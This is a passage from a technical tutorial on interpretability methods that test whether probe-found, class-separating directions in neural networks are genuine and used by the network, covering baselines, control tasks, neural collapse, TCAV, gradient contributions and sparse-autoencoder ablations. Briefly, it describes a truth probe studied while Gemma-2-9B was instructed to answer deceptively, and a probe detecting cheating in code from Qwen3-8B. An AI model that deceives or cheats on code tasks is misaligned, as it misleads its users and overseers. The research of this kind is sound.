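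Very small classes need extra care. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-Dimensional Spherical Layer* describes how, in high dimensions and under broad assumptions, a hyperplane can almost surely separate any single point from all the rest, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. So a direction that picks out one odd input means little unless it also picks out new inputs of the same kind.

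### What the input already gives

Held-out accuracy shows that the separation is real, but it may already have been present in the pixels. Gherardi measured this for handwritten 3s and 7s. To make the comparison with Cover's formula fair, Gherardi shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels, kept 1,000 per digit and added some noise. The full set of 2,000 images was probably not separable, since a standard algorithm found no boundary in 100,000 iterations. But subsets of 400 images were separable about $10^{24}$ times as often as they would be under random labels. Half of the subsets with about 560 images were separable, whereas with random labels the size at which half are separable is 200. When Gherardi shuffled the labels, separability fell to the level Cover's formula predicts.

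Classes can be separable in the raw inputs, before a network processes them. Before crediting a hidden layer with a class-separating direction, a researcher should fit the same estimator to the raw inputs, with the same split, and use the result as a baseline. For all ten digits, the first probe in Alain and Bengio's untrained classifier had an error of 8%. That probe's input is little more than pixels, so the baseline is probably about 92% accuracy, and a hidden layer that scores 95% has added three percentage points.

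Probes on text also need a baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which tracks moral distinctions in language models during training, uses a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. For one of the paper's datasets, a probe on the hidden layers has to beat this classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

### An untrained network of the same width

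Multiplying the input by a weight matrix can't raise the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach, because a linear classifier on the result is also a linear classifier on the input. The nonlinearity can raise it, even when the weights are random. Suppose class A contains the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and class B contains $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates them. Suppose also that two hidden units have weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and each outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The inputs in class A then give the activation vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and both inputs in class B give $(0,0)$. The sum of the two activations is 2 for class A and 0 for class B, so it separates the classes perfectly.

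A wide layer with random weights will contain some units close to these two, and a probe can give them large weights. Such units are called *random features* because they respond to combinations of inputs that neither a person nor training selected. They explain why probe error fell with depth in Alain and Bengio's untrained network.

Random layers also preserve most differences between inputs. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves this for inputs of length 1 that are all at least $\delta$ apart, where $\delta$ is small compared with one over the network's depth. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability each input's activation vector at every layer has a component of at least $\delta/2$ perpendicular to any other input's. The width in the theorem grows as $1/\delta^6$, so halving $\delta$ multiplies the width by 64. The result covers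 pairs of inputs, not classes, so it explains why a random layer can preserve the differences a probe uses, but not how much the layer helps the probe.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove an upper limit on the probability that a random layer increases separability. This limit rises with the number of units, and they argue that widening the layer makes an increase more likely. But the probability could stay low even as the limit rises, and they acknowledge that they could not prove the lower limit that the argument needs.

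The control is to reinitialize the same architecture with random weights and run the same probe on the same inputs, preferably for several random draws. The width has to match because a narrower random network has fewer random features, which would make the trained network look better than it should.

This untrained baseline can be well above chance and still fall far below the trained model's accuracy. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports results for probes that distinguish pairs of contrasting categories in a language model. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50%. On the untrained model, median accuracy was 65.3% in the residual stream (the running sum that each transformer layer adds to) and 80.2% in the hidden units. On the trained model it was at least 99.8%. Training clearly made these categories easier to decode, but comparing the trained score only with 50% would overstate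 the improvement.

Training can also make a class harder to decode. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compares trained and untrained image networks after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. When few labels were replaced, the trained networks' best layers gave better test accuracy. When 80% were replaced, one decoding method did better on the untrained network in three combinations of network and dataset, including a small network on MNIST.

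In very wide networks, training may barely move the hidden weights at all. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. If training moves every $w_i$ by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, each term changes by about $1/m$. The $m$ changes can add up to a change of about 1 in the output, which is enough to turn one class into another. With 10,000 units, each weight vector has moved by only about 0.01, and the activations have hardly changed. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023), in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*, describe the same contrast in terms of kernels, which record how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. In infinitely wide networks the kernels stay fixed, while in finite ones they adapt to the data.

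If a network's hidden weights barely change during training, the class is about as separable afterward as before, so a probe does about as well on the trained network as on the untrained baseline. The output layer may still depend entirely on that separation, because the hidden layer is its only input. Similar scores are therefore evidence that training didn't put the class information in the layer, but not that later layers don't use it.

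### The probe's own capacity

A probe with many parameters can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language model made of recurrent layers. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

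| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, but its memorisation was 21.6 points higher. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and removed much of the memorisation. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, so making a probe linear isn't enough to prevent memorisation.

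Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe relies on word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. An untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors was almost as accurate as the second layer (96.3), but its selectivity was lower (20.6).

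High selectivity does not show that a layer learned the property, because an untrained layer reached a selectivity of 20.6. It may well still indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is the common reading and the one given in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The two controls answer different objections, so a researcher needs both.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also raises an objection to the control task itself. It replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt that makes the language model output the tags. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the control score depends partly on the activations, which contain the word identity that determines each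 random tag. If so, selectivity measures both the probe's capacity and how easily word identity can be read from the layer, so it is safest to use it for comparing probes on the same layer.

Control tasks need something that recurs in the data. If every image appears only once, a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that applies to new images. But if a dataset has several photographs of each object, a researcher can give each object a random label and test the probe on new photographs of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model leads to the right answer. Copying states from early positions works more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position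 a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Shuffling labels example by example is a weaker test of capacity. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from its activations. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy. A probe that also learns which tokens to attend to reached 87.98%, but did no better than chance when trained on random labels. The paper concludes that the probe reads out information and doesn't do extra computation. But random labels contain nothing to learn, so any probe trained on them will be at chance on the real answers, however much it can compute. The control is good evidence against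 a flaw in the evaluation, but it doesn't show how much the probe's own computation contributes to its accuracy.

### What training leaves behind

A direction may still be a by-product of training even if it holds up on new inputs, it separates the classes better than the raw input and the untrained network do, and a simple probe can find it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tests for this with control datasets in which a property never varies and so can't help with the task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on ordinary sets of the same size.

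They then probed for tense using sentences in both tenses. In one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%. For subject number, the scores were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of the tense score came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In networks trained on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the score from 82.5% to 61.4%. The control still made little difference when the vectors started out random: the score was 63.1% after training on past-tense pairs and 63.8% after training on ordinary pairs. So the pretrained vectors explain why the scores were high, but not why they stayed above chance when tense was useless for the task.

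The researchers also built an artificial task to rule out any hidden use for the property. The network saw two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same one. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, so it was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. When they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the smaller networks retained less about the *c*. Extra width therefore makes a probe more likely to find information the task doesn't need. This effect is separate from any extra copies of the class that a wide network learns.

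A network can't be trained to predict the output class on data where the class never varies, so the nearest equivalent is a network trained without labels. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes an image network whose hidden layers receive no label information. A linear probe newly trained on the finished network reached 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 47.3% on a version with a hundred classes. Learning about images in general was enough to make the classes partly separable. Where such a network is available, it is a stricter baseline than a network with random weights for testing whether training on the classes created the direction.

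### Separation that grows from layer to layer

A steady rise in separability across layers looks like better evidence than a high score at one layer, because it suggests that the network is working towards the answer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that the rise can be remarkably regular. They measure *separation fuzziness*,

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S_W\, S_B^{+}\right) ,$$

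where $S_W$ and $S_B$ are the same two spreads as in LDA, and $S_B^{+}$ is a version of the inverse that works when $S_B$ has no ordinary one. A small $D$ means compact classes that are far apart. After $l$ layers, they found

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0 ,$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so each layer removes about the same fraction of the remaining fuzziness. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, $\rho$ was 0.818. Fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and had fallen to about 2% of its original value by the last hidden layer.

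Before training, fuzziness could even increase with depth, and in the 20-layer network the regular pattern appeared only after about 100 passes through the data. Training therefore produces the pattern. However, He and Su measured it on the training data, late in training, so it doesn't show how well the layers separate new inputs.

Fuzziness also isn't the same thing as linear separability. For two classes of equal size, the formula reduces to

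$$D = \frac{4\,\sigma_\Delta^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the variance within each class along the difference of means. This is 4 divided by Fisher's ratio along that one direction. In the earlier two-unit example with correlated noise, $D = 1$. A weight matrix that makes the noise equal in every direction lowers $D$ to 0.19, yet the best linear classifier still makes 1.1% errors. A drop in fuzziness can mean that a layer has rearranged the classes so that a simple average finds them, without making anything newly decodable.

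Zhang and colleagues measure separability by comparing every activation vector $a_i$ in one class with every $b_j$ in the other:

$$\mathrm{LS}_1 = \max_{\omega} \frac{\left|\sum_{i,j} \omega \cdot (a_i - b_j)\right|}{\sum_{i,j} \left|\omega \cdot (a_i - b_j)\right|} .$$

If the coordinates along $\omega$ are 1 and 3 in one class and 0 and 2 in the other, the four differences are 1, −1, 3 and 1, and the ratio is 4/6. It reaches 1 only if every difference has the same sign, which means the direction separates the classes perfectly. In networks trained to tell aeroplanes from cars, the measure rose with training accuracy and was higher in layers nearer the output.

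For the larger networks, Zhang and colleagues computed the measure on 500 images. By Cover's theorem, some direction will generally separate 500 points perfectly in a layer with more than 500 units, so the true maximum would be 1 at every such layer, trained or not. Their curves avoid this only because they saved computation by using the difference of means instead of the best direction. The curves therefore show separation along the difference of means, as fuzziness does.

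A rise in separability across layers doesn't require training on the classes either. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* reports that linear readout accuracy increased with depth in a network trained without labels on sequences of images. Shuffling the order of the images reduced this accuracy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' networks, however, a different label-free method made the classes less separable than they were in the raw images, and training with labels then quickly reversed this.

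Probe accuracy also can't measure further progress once it is near 100%, because it stops changing. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that all later layers then look the same. The probe's margin can still vary. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, the median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8 over training, while accuracy stayed at its ceiling.

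Even a well-measured rise in separation doesn't show which direction the network uses. Let the class be $y = \pm 1$, and let two units both equal $y$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Then $\Delta = (2,2)$ and $D = 0.5$. If the next layer reduces the noise variance in both units to 0.25, $D$ falls to 0.125. $D$ would be the same whether the output used only unit 1, only unit 2, or their sum, because $D$, like a probe's fit, doesn't depend on the outgoing weights.

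## Comparing the direction with what later layers read

The weights after a layer determine which directions in that layer affect the output, so a researcher can test a fitted direction by comparing it with those directions. This comparison gives an exact answer at the last hidden layer, but at earlier layers it gives an estimate that varies from input to input.

### The last hidden layer

A classifier's output layer computes one score, called a *logit*, for each class:

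$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i ,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the last hidden layer and $w_i$ holds the weights for class $i$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the network prefers class $i$ to class $j$ whenever the gap $z_i - z_j$ is positive. Moving $h$ by $t$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the gap by exactly

$$t\,(w_i - w_j)\cdot v .$$

This holds for every input and step size because the logits are linear in $h$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$, moving along it doesn't change the difference between the two classes' logits, no matter how well $v$ separates the classes. Unit 1 in the first two-unit network is an example, since $v$ is $(1, 0)$ and the output weights are $(0, 1)$.

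Only the differences between weight vectors matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With ten classes, these differences span at most nine dimensions. A last hidden layer with 512 units therefore has at least 503 dimensions along which activations can move without affecting the probabilities. A random unit vector has on average 9/512, or 1.8%, of its squared length in the nine dimensions that matter, which is a useful baseline for judging how close a fitted direction lies to them.

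A direction can also affect the gap between two logits too little to change the answer. Suppose the logit for 3 exceeds the logit for 8 by 6 on some image, and $(w_8 - w_3)\cdot v = 0.5$. If the averages of the two classes are 2 apart along $v$, moving the image's activation that far along $v$ changes the gap by only 1, so the network still answers 3.

The average gap in class $i$ differs from the average gap in class $j$ by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot(\mu_i - \mu_j)$. The part of this that comes from $v$ is

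$$\big[(w_i - w_j)\cdot v\big]\;\big[v \cdot (\mu_i - \mu_j)\big] ,$$

and over a full set of perpendicular directions the parts add up to the total. A difference-of-means fit maximises the second factor without using the first.

Even this product can miss a direction the network uses. In the example with correlated noise, the class averages differed by $(2, 0)$ and the best readout was $(1, -0.9)$. If the output layer uses that readout, unit 1 accounts for $1 \times 2 = 2$, which is the whole average difference in the output, and unit 2 accounts for $-0.9 \times 0 = 0$. The output still depends on unit 2, because unit 2 cancels noise in unit 1.

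Many language models rescale the activation vector just before applying the output weights, so the exact formula applies only to the rescaled vector.

### Neural collapse

When a classifier trains for long enough, the fitted direction nearly matches the direction the network uses at the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. According to *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov, 2026), the activation vectors of each class gather at the class average late in training. The averages move to the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four). Each class's weight vector lines up with its average, and the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average.

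If $\bar\mu$ is the centre of the simplex and $w_i = c\,(\mu_i - \bar\mu)$ for every class, then

$$w_i - w_j = c\,(\mu_i - \mu_j) ,$$

so the difference of means is the direction the output layer reads.

The training objective explains why the weights line up. Suppose the network minimises the average cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct class, plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ for each class. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is zero, which gives

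$$\lambda\, w_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{1}[y_n = i] - p_i(x_n)\big)\,h_n .$$

Here $p_i(x_n)$ is the probability that input $n$ belongs to class $i$, according to the network, and $\mathbf{1}[y_n = i]$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Each weight vector is thus a sum of activation vectors, with positive coefficients for inputs in the class and negative ones for all others. Now suppose that the classes are the same size, that every input sits exactly at its class average, and that each wrong class gets the same small probability $q$. The sum then reduces to

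$$\lambda\, w_i = q\,(\mu_i - \bar\mu) .$$

The assumptions in this derivation matter in practice. If some inputs have much larger errors than others, they get larger coefficients and pull the weights away from the class averages, as in logistic regression. Unequal class sizes also break the symmetry. The collapse happens late in training, after the network classifies nearly all its training inputs correctly. If training stops earlier, the network may not reach it. Even after the collapse, new inputs can still scatter around the class averages.

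A collapsed layer has so little variance left within each class that LDA needs shrinkage there even with many more samples than units.

A researcher can check for alignment by computing the cosine between $\mu_8 - \mu_3$ and $w_8 - w_3$. A high value means the fitted direction is close to the one the output layer reads.

### Networks built around discriminants

Some networks are designed so that the fitted directions match the ones the network uses. In DeepLDA, which Dorfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, LDA replaces the usual output layer, and training adjusts the earlier layers to improve Fisher's criterion. According to Bolatov and colleagues, maximising the criterion directly was unstable. Training increased the largest eigenvalue but did little to separate poorly separated classes, so Dorfer and colleagues changed the objective to focus on the smallest eigenvalues.

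Bolatov and colleagues tried maximum likelihood instead, treating each class as a Gaussian with its own average and a shared covariance. This also failed when all the parameters were trained together. A Gaussian's density at its centre grows without limit as its covariance shrinks, so training can raise the likelihood by shrinking every class to a point, even if two classes end up at the same point. In a test with three synthetic classes, two merged and test accuracy was 66.6%, about what a classifier gets when it can't distinguish two of three equally common classes.

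Their solution fixes the class averages at the corners of a simplex, 6 units apart, and gives all classes one variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Test accuracy on the synthetic data rose to 99.4%. On three standard image datasets, the design did about as well as an ordinary softmax output. Moving along $v$ in this layer changes the log-odds of class $i$ over class $j$ by

$$\frac{t\,(\mu_i - \mu_j)\cdot v}{\sigma^2} ,$$

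so the used direction for each pair is the line between two corners that the researchers chose before training. For $K$ classes the layer has only $K-1$ units, which leaves no direction unread.

The design answers this question only for the simplex layer. In their image networks, the 256-unit layer before it feeds into it through a linear map. With ten classes, the map keeps nine dimensions, so at least 247 of the 256 have no effect on the output.

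### Gradients in earlier layers

From an earlier layer, the logit $z_k$ is a nonlinear function of the activation vector $h$. For a small step $t$ along $v$, it changes by about

$$t\,\nabla z_k(h)\cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla z_k(h)$ replaces the weight vector $w_k$, but it varies with the input. Suppose a later unit outputs $\max(0, c - 3)$, where $c$ is the coordinate along $v$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is 0 for an input with $c = 2$ and 1 for an input with $c = 4$, so a small change along $v$ affects the unit's output only for the second input.

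TCAV, the sensitivity test that Pahde and colleagues examined, summarises these derivatives over a whole class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it for concepts that a user defines with examples. To test whether stripes affect how an image network recognises zebras, the steps are:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. In one case, 30 images per concept were enough.
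2. Fit a linear classifier to the two sets' activations at one layer, and take the unit vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary.
3. For every zebra image, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along $v$.
4. Compute the score, which is the fraction of zebra images with a positive derivative.
5. Repeat the fit with new random images, usually 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

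The last step is necessary because a classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, even two random ones. In GoogleNet, an image classifier, dots received a high score for zebras at one layer, but the test rejected that score. A researcher can apply the method to a class-separating direction by using images of 8s and 3s as the two sets and the gap $z_8 - z_3$ in place of the logit.

The score uses only the sign of each derivative. At the last hidden layer, the derivative is the same for every input, so any direction that isn't exactly perpendicular to the readout scores 0 or 1, even a random direction with a tiny effect. Random directions average 0.5 only over many draws. A significant result therefore shows that the effect has a consistent sign, but not that it is large. Kim and colleagues mention that a different score could include the derivative's size, and it makes sense to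 report this size alongside those for directions fitted to two random sets. Their test also uses the same concept images in every repeat, so it can't detect whether the striped images all share some other property, such as high contrast.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then estimated how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without any. For cabs, accuracy on these pictures and the TCAV score for the image both stayed high. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two classes and four networks.

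A derivative describes only very small changes, so it can miss a dependence completely. The network in the earlier example outputs 1 whenever $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5. At $(0,0)$, a tiny increase in $h_1$ doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero, but an interchange that sets $h_1$ to 1 flips the output. A derivative can also overstate a direction's importance, because a direction with a large derivative may hardly vary among real inputs and so explain little of what the network does.

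### From gradients to contributions

Both errors shrink if the measure accounts for how far the activation moves and averages the gradient along the way. *Integrated gradients* does this for an output $y$ and a path from a reference vector $h_0$ to the actual one. Applied to a direction $v$, it gives the contribution

$$C_v = \big[v\cdot(h - h_0)\big]\int_0^1 v\cdot\nabla y\big(h_0 + s(h - h_0)\big)\,ds .$$

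Suppose $y = \min(c, 1)$, where the coordinate $c$ has a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 5. The gradient at 5 is zero, so using it alone would miss the coordinate's influence. Along the path from 0 to 5, the gradient is 1 for the first fifth and 0 afterwards. Its average is therefore 0.2, and the contribution is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, which equals the change in $y$. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the contributions add up to the total change in $y$. At the last hidden layer the gradient is constant, and the formula reduces to the product of separation and readout.

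In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) based their CODEC method on contributions of this kind. They computed each ResNet-50 channel's contribution to the highest logit for 50,000 ImageNet images. Activations in this network can't be negative, but contributions can, so a very active channel may lower the logit. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many channels were active on an image but did little to determine its class.

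CODEC then looks for groups of channels that act together. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a larger set. Although the autoencoder had no class labels, its patterns matched ImageNet classes more closely when it was trained on contributions than on activations, especially in the middle layers.

To test the patterns, Melander and colleagues removed the channels with the largest weights in the pattern that best matched a class. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best patterns, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. When they kept only those channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing them by activation. This is expected,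 since only the contributions include information about later layers, but it shows that a researcher who relies on activations alone can choose the wrong channels.

In a vision transformer, choosing channels by their contributions again worked better than choosing them by their activations, but the ablations were less effective than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues suggest that their way of summing over positions, which suits convolutional networks, may not suit transformers.

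### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

Sparse autoencoders also make it possible to take a probe's direction apart and ask which parts of it affect the output. A sparse autoencoder fitted to activations approximates each vector as

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is the fixed direction of one *feature* and $f_i$ is how active that feature is on the input. A probe with weights $w$ then gets $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ of its score from feature $i$.

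In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this to study a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The model was told to answer deceptively and judged factual statements as "True" or "False". The researchers ranked 16,384 features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe. They also ranked them by the average size of the derivative of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to $f_i$. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, although chance would give about 2.

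Removing the whole truth direction from layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use it in this setting. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 12.1%, while removing the 16 features closest to the probe flipped only 6.8%. Separate runs compared more ways of choosing the 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
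|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score, including activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest derivatives | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The low figure for the features with the largest derivatives shows that gradients alone don't measure a feature's effect. Removing feature $i$ changes the logit gap by roughly $-f_i$ times the derivative, so a feature with a large derivative has little effect if it is rarely active. Closeness to the probe also ignores how often a feature is active. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 features did almost as much as the whole direction, even though the selection used only the probe's score and not the model's answers. The probe was therefore a good guide to what the model uses, but only when its weights were combined with the features' activity.

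Tiwari and colleagues argue that the features that ranked highly on both lists succeeded because they were active as well as aligned with the probe. That explanation is incomplete, because neither ranking measures activity, and they report that the derivative ranking was almost uncorrelated with activity.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence how readily the model answers "True", and removing them did not make it honest. The flip rate didn't rise steadily with the number of features. It reached 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the higher-ranked ones.

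This approach depends on the autoencoder preserving the information the probe uses. For a probe that detects cheating in code written by another model, Qwen3-8B, the reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the features closest to the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations and almost none on the original ones. The truth results don't have this problem, but they come from one model, one layer and one kind of instruction.

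In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared probes with outputs by tracing both back through earlier layers. They studied four concepts in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using difference-of-means directions as probes. They replaced the main nonlinear part of each layer with sparse features. For every prompt, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score and, separately, to the logit of the next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one of the two results or those that appeared in both, and recorded whether the most likely next token changed.

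| Model and concept | Probe's score, before and after removing probe-only features | Tokens changed, probe-only | Tokens changed, logit-only | Tokens changed, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 → −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 → −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |
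| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 → −0.10 | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 → 2.40 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 → 0.39 | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The experiment's design produces part of the contrast between 0% and 100%. The logit result keeps the features that account for 80% of the estimated effect on the next token. The probe-only features are by definition not among them, so removing them is unlikely to change the token often. In Gemma, the logit-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. The tables include no random sets of the same size, so some of the 100% may come from removing hundreds of features of any kind.

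Two of the Llama rows are weak evidence for other reasons. The truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate and had about 11 features of its own, and removing them left its score unchanged. For sentiment, the ablation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero, although the paper describes it as reducing the size of the score.

For toxicity in Gemma, the probe's score fell by an average of 60% over 50 prompts, but the next token never changed. The coordinate along that direction evidently has little influence on the next word in these prompts, though it might influence later words, which the experiment didn't measure. Removing the shared features changed both the probe's score and many of the tokens, so Palit and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on distinct circuits. For truthfulness in Gemma, removing these features lowered the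 score by 93% and changed 67% of the tokens.

### One feature, two output heads

The truth direction affected the output when the model had to answer "True" or "False". It might have had no effect on a different output, because each output has its own readout. Even in a digit classifier, a direction can be perpendicular to $w_8 - w_3$ but not to $w_7 - w_1$, so it affects the choice between 7 and 1 but not the choice between 8 and 3.

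Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues found a clear case of this in PolarBERT (*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, 2026). PolarBERT is a transformer for data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers. Separate *heads*, small networks that each produce one kind of output, take only this summary as input. One head estimates the direction a neutrino came from.

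A sparse autoencoder fitted to the summaries gave a feature that is active on bright events with little noise. It is more active on a randomly chosen event of this kind than on a randomly chosen dim, noisy one 91% of the time. Removing the feature raised the direction head's average error by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features that were active equally often. Writing the feature's typical values for clean events into noisy ones also left the estimated direction essentially unchanged. Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the estimate by 56 degrees.

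The researchers then froze the network and trained a second head to predict how large the direction head's error would be. Interventions showed that this head does depend on the bright-clean feature. Both heads received the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the heads. A claim that a network uses a direction should therefore specify which output it affects, since a direction with no effect on one output may still be useful for another.

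Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tested whether the direction head might use brightness and cleanliness information spread across many features. They removed all 194 features whose activity fell steadily as events became noisier, apart from one that was active on most events. The direction estimates stayed essentially the same in three of four autoencoders trained from different random starts. In the fourth, the estimates shifted by about 10 degrees because the removed features included one that the reconstruction needed for other reasons.

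The excluded feature mattered most to the direction head. Its activity rises with brightness on average, but it doesn't cleanly separate bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim, clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also made the estimates worse, so the head doesn't treat a higher value as a brighter event. The head seems to depend on the feature staying within its normal range.

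## Changing activations along the direction

A gradient predicts how the output would respond to a small change in an activation. Interchange and steering change the activation by a realistic amount and measure the response, so they don't rely on a linear approximation. But the result means little without well-chosen pairs of inputs, a prediction made in advance, and other directions for comparison.

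### Pairs and predictions

An interchange needs pairs of inputs from different classes, such as a base image of a 3 and a source image of an 8. Neither image should have been used in the fit, and the network should classify both correctly. The images should otherwise differ as little as possible, for example in stroke thickness, so that the interchange changes only the class. Closely matched pairs are easier to make with text. In a forum post about the language model GPT-J, Fabien used pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Pairs from the same class are a useful check, since an interchange between two 3s shouldn't change the answer.

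The researcher should decide what output to expect before running the experiment. If the direction carries the class, changing a 3's coordinate along it to that of an 8 should make the network answer 8, not just any digit other than 3.

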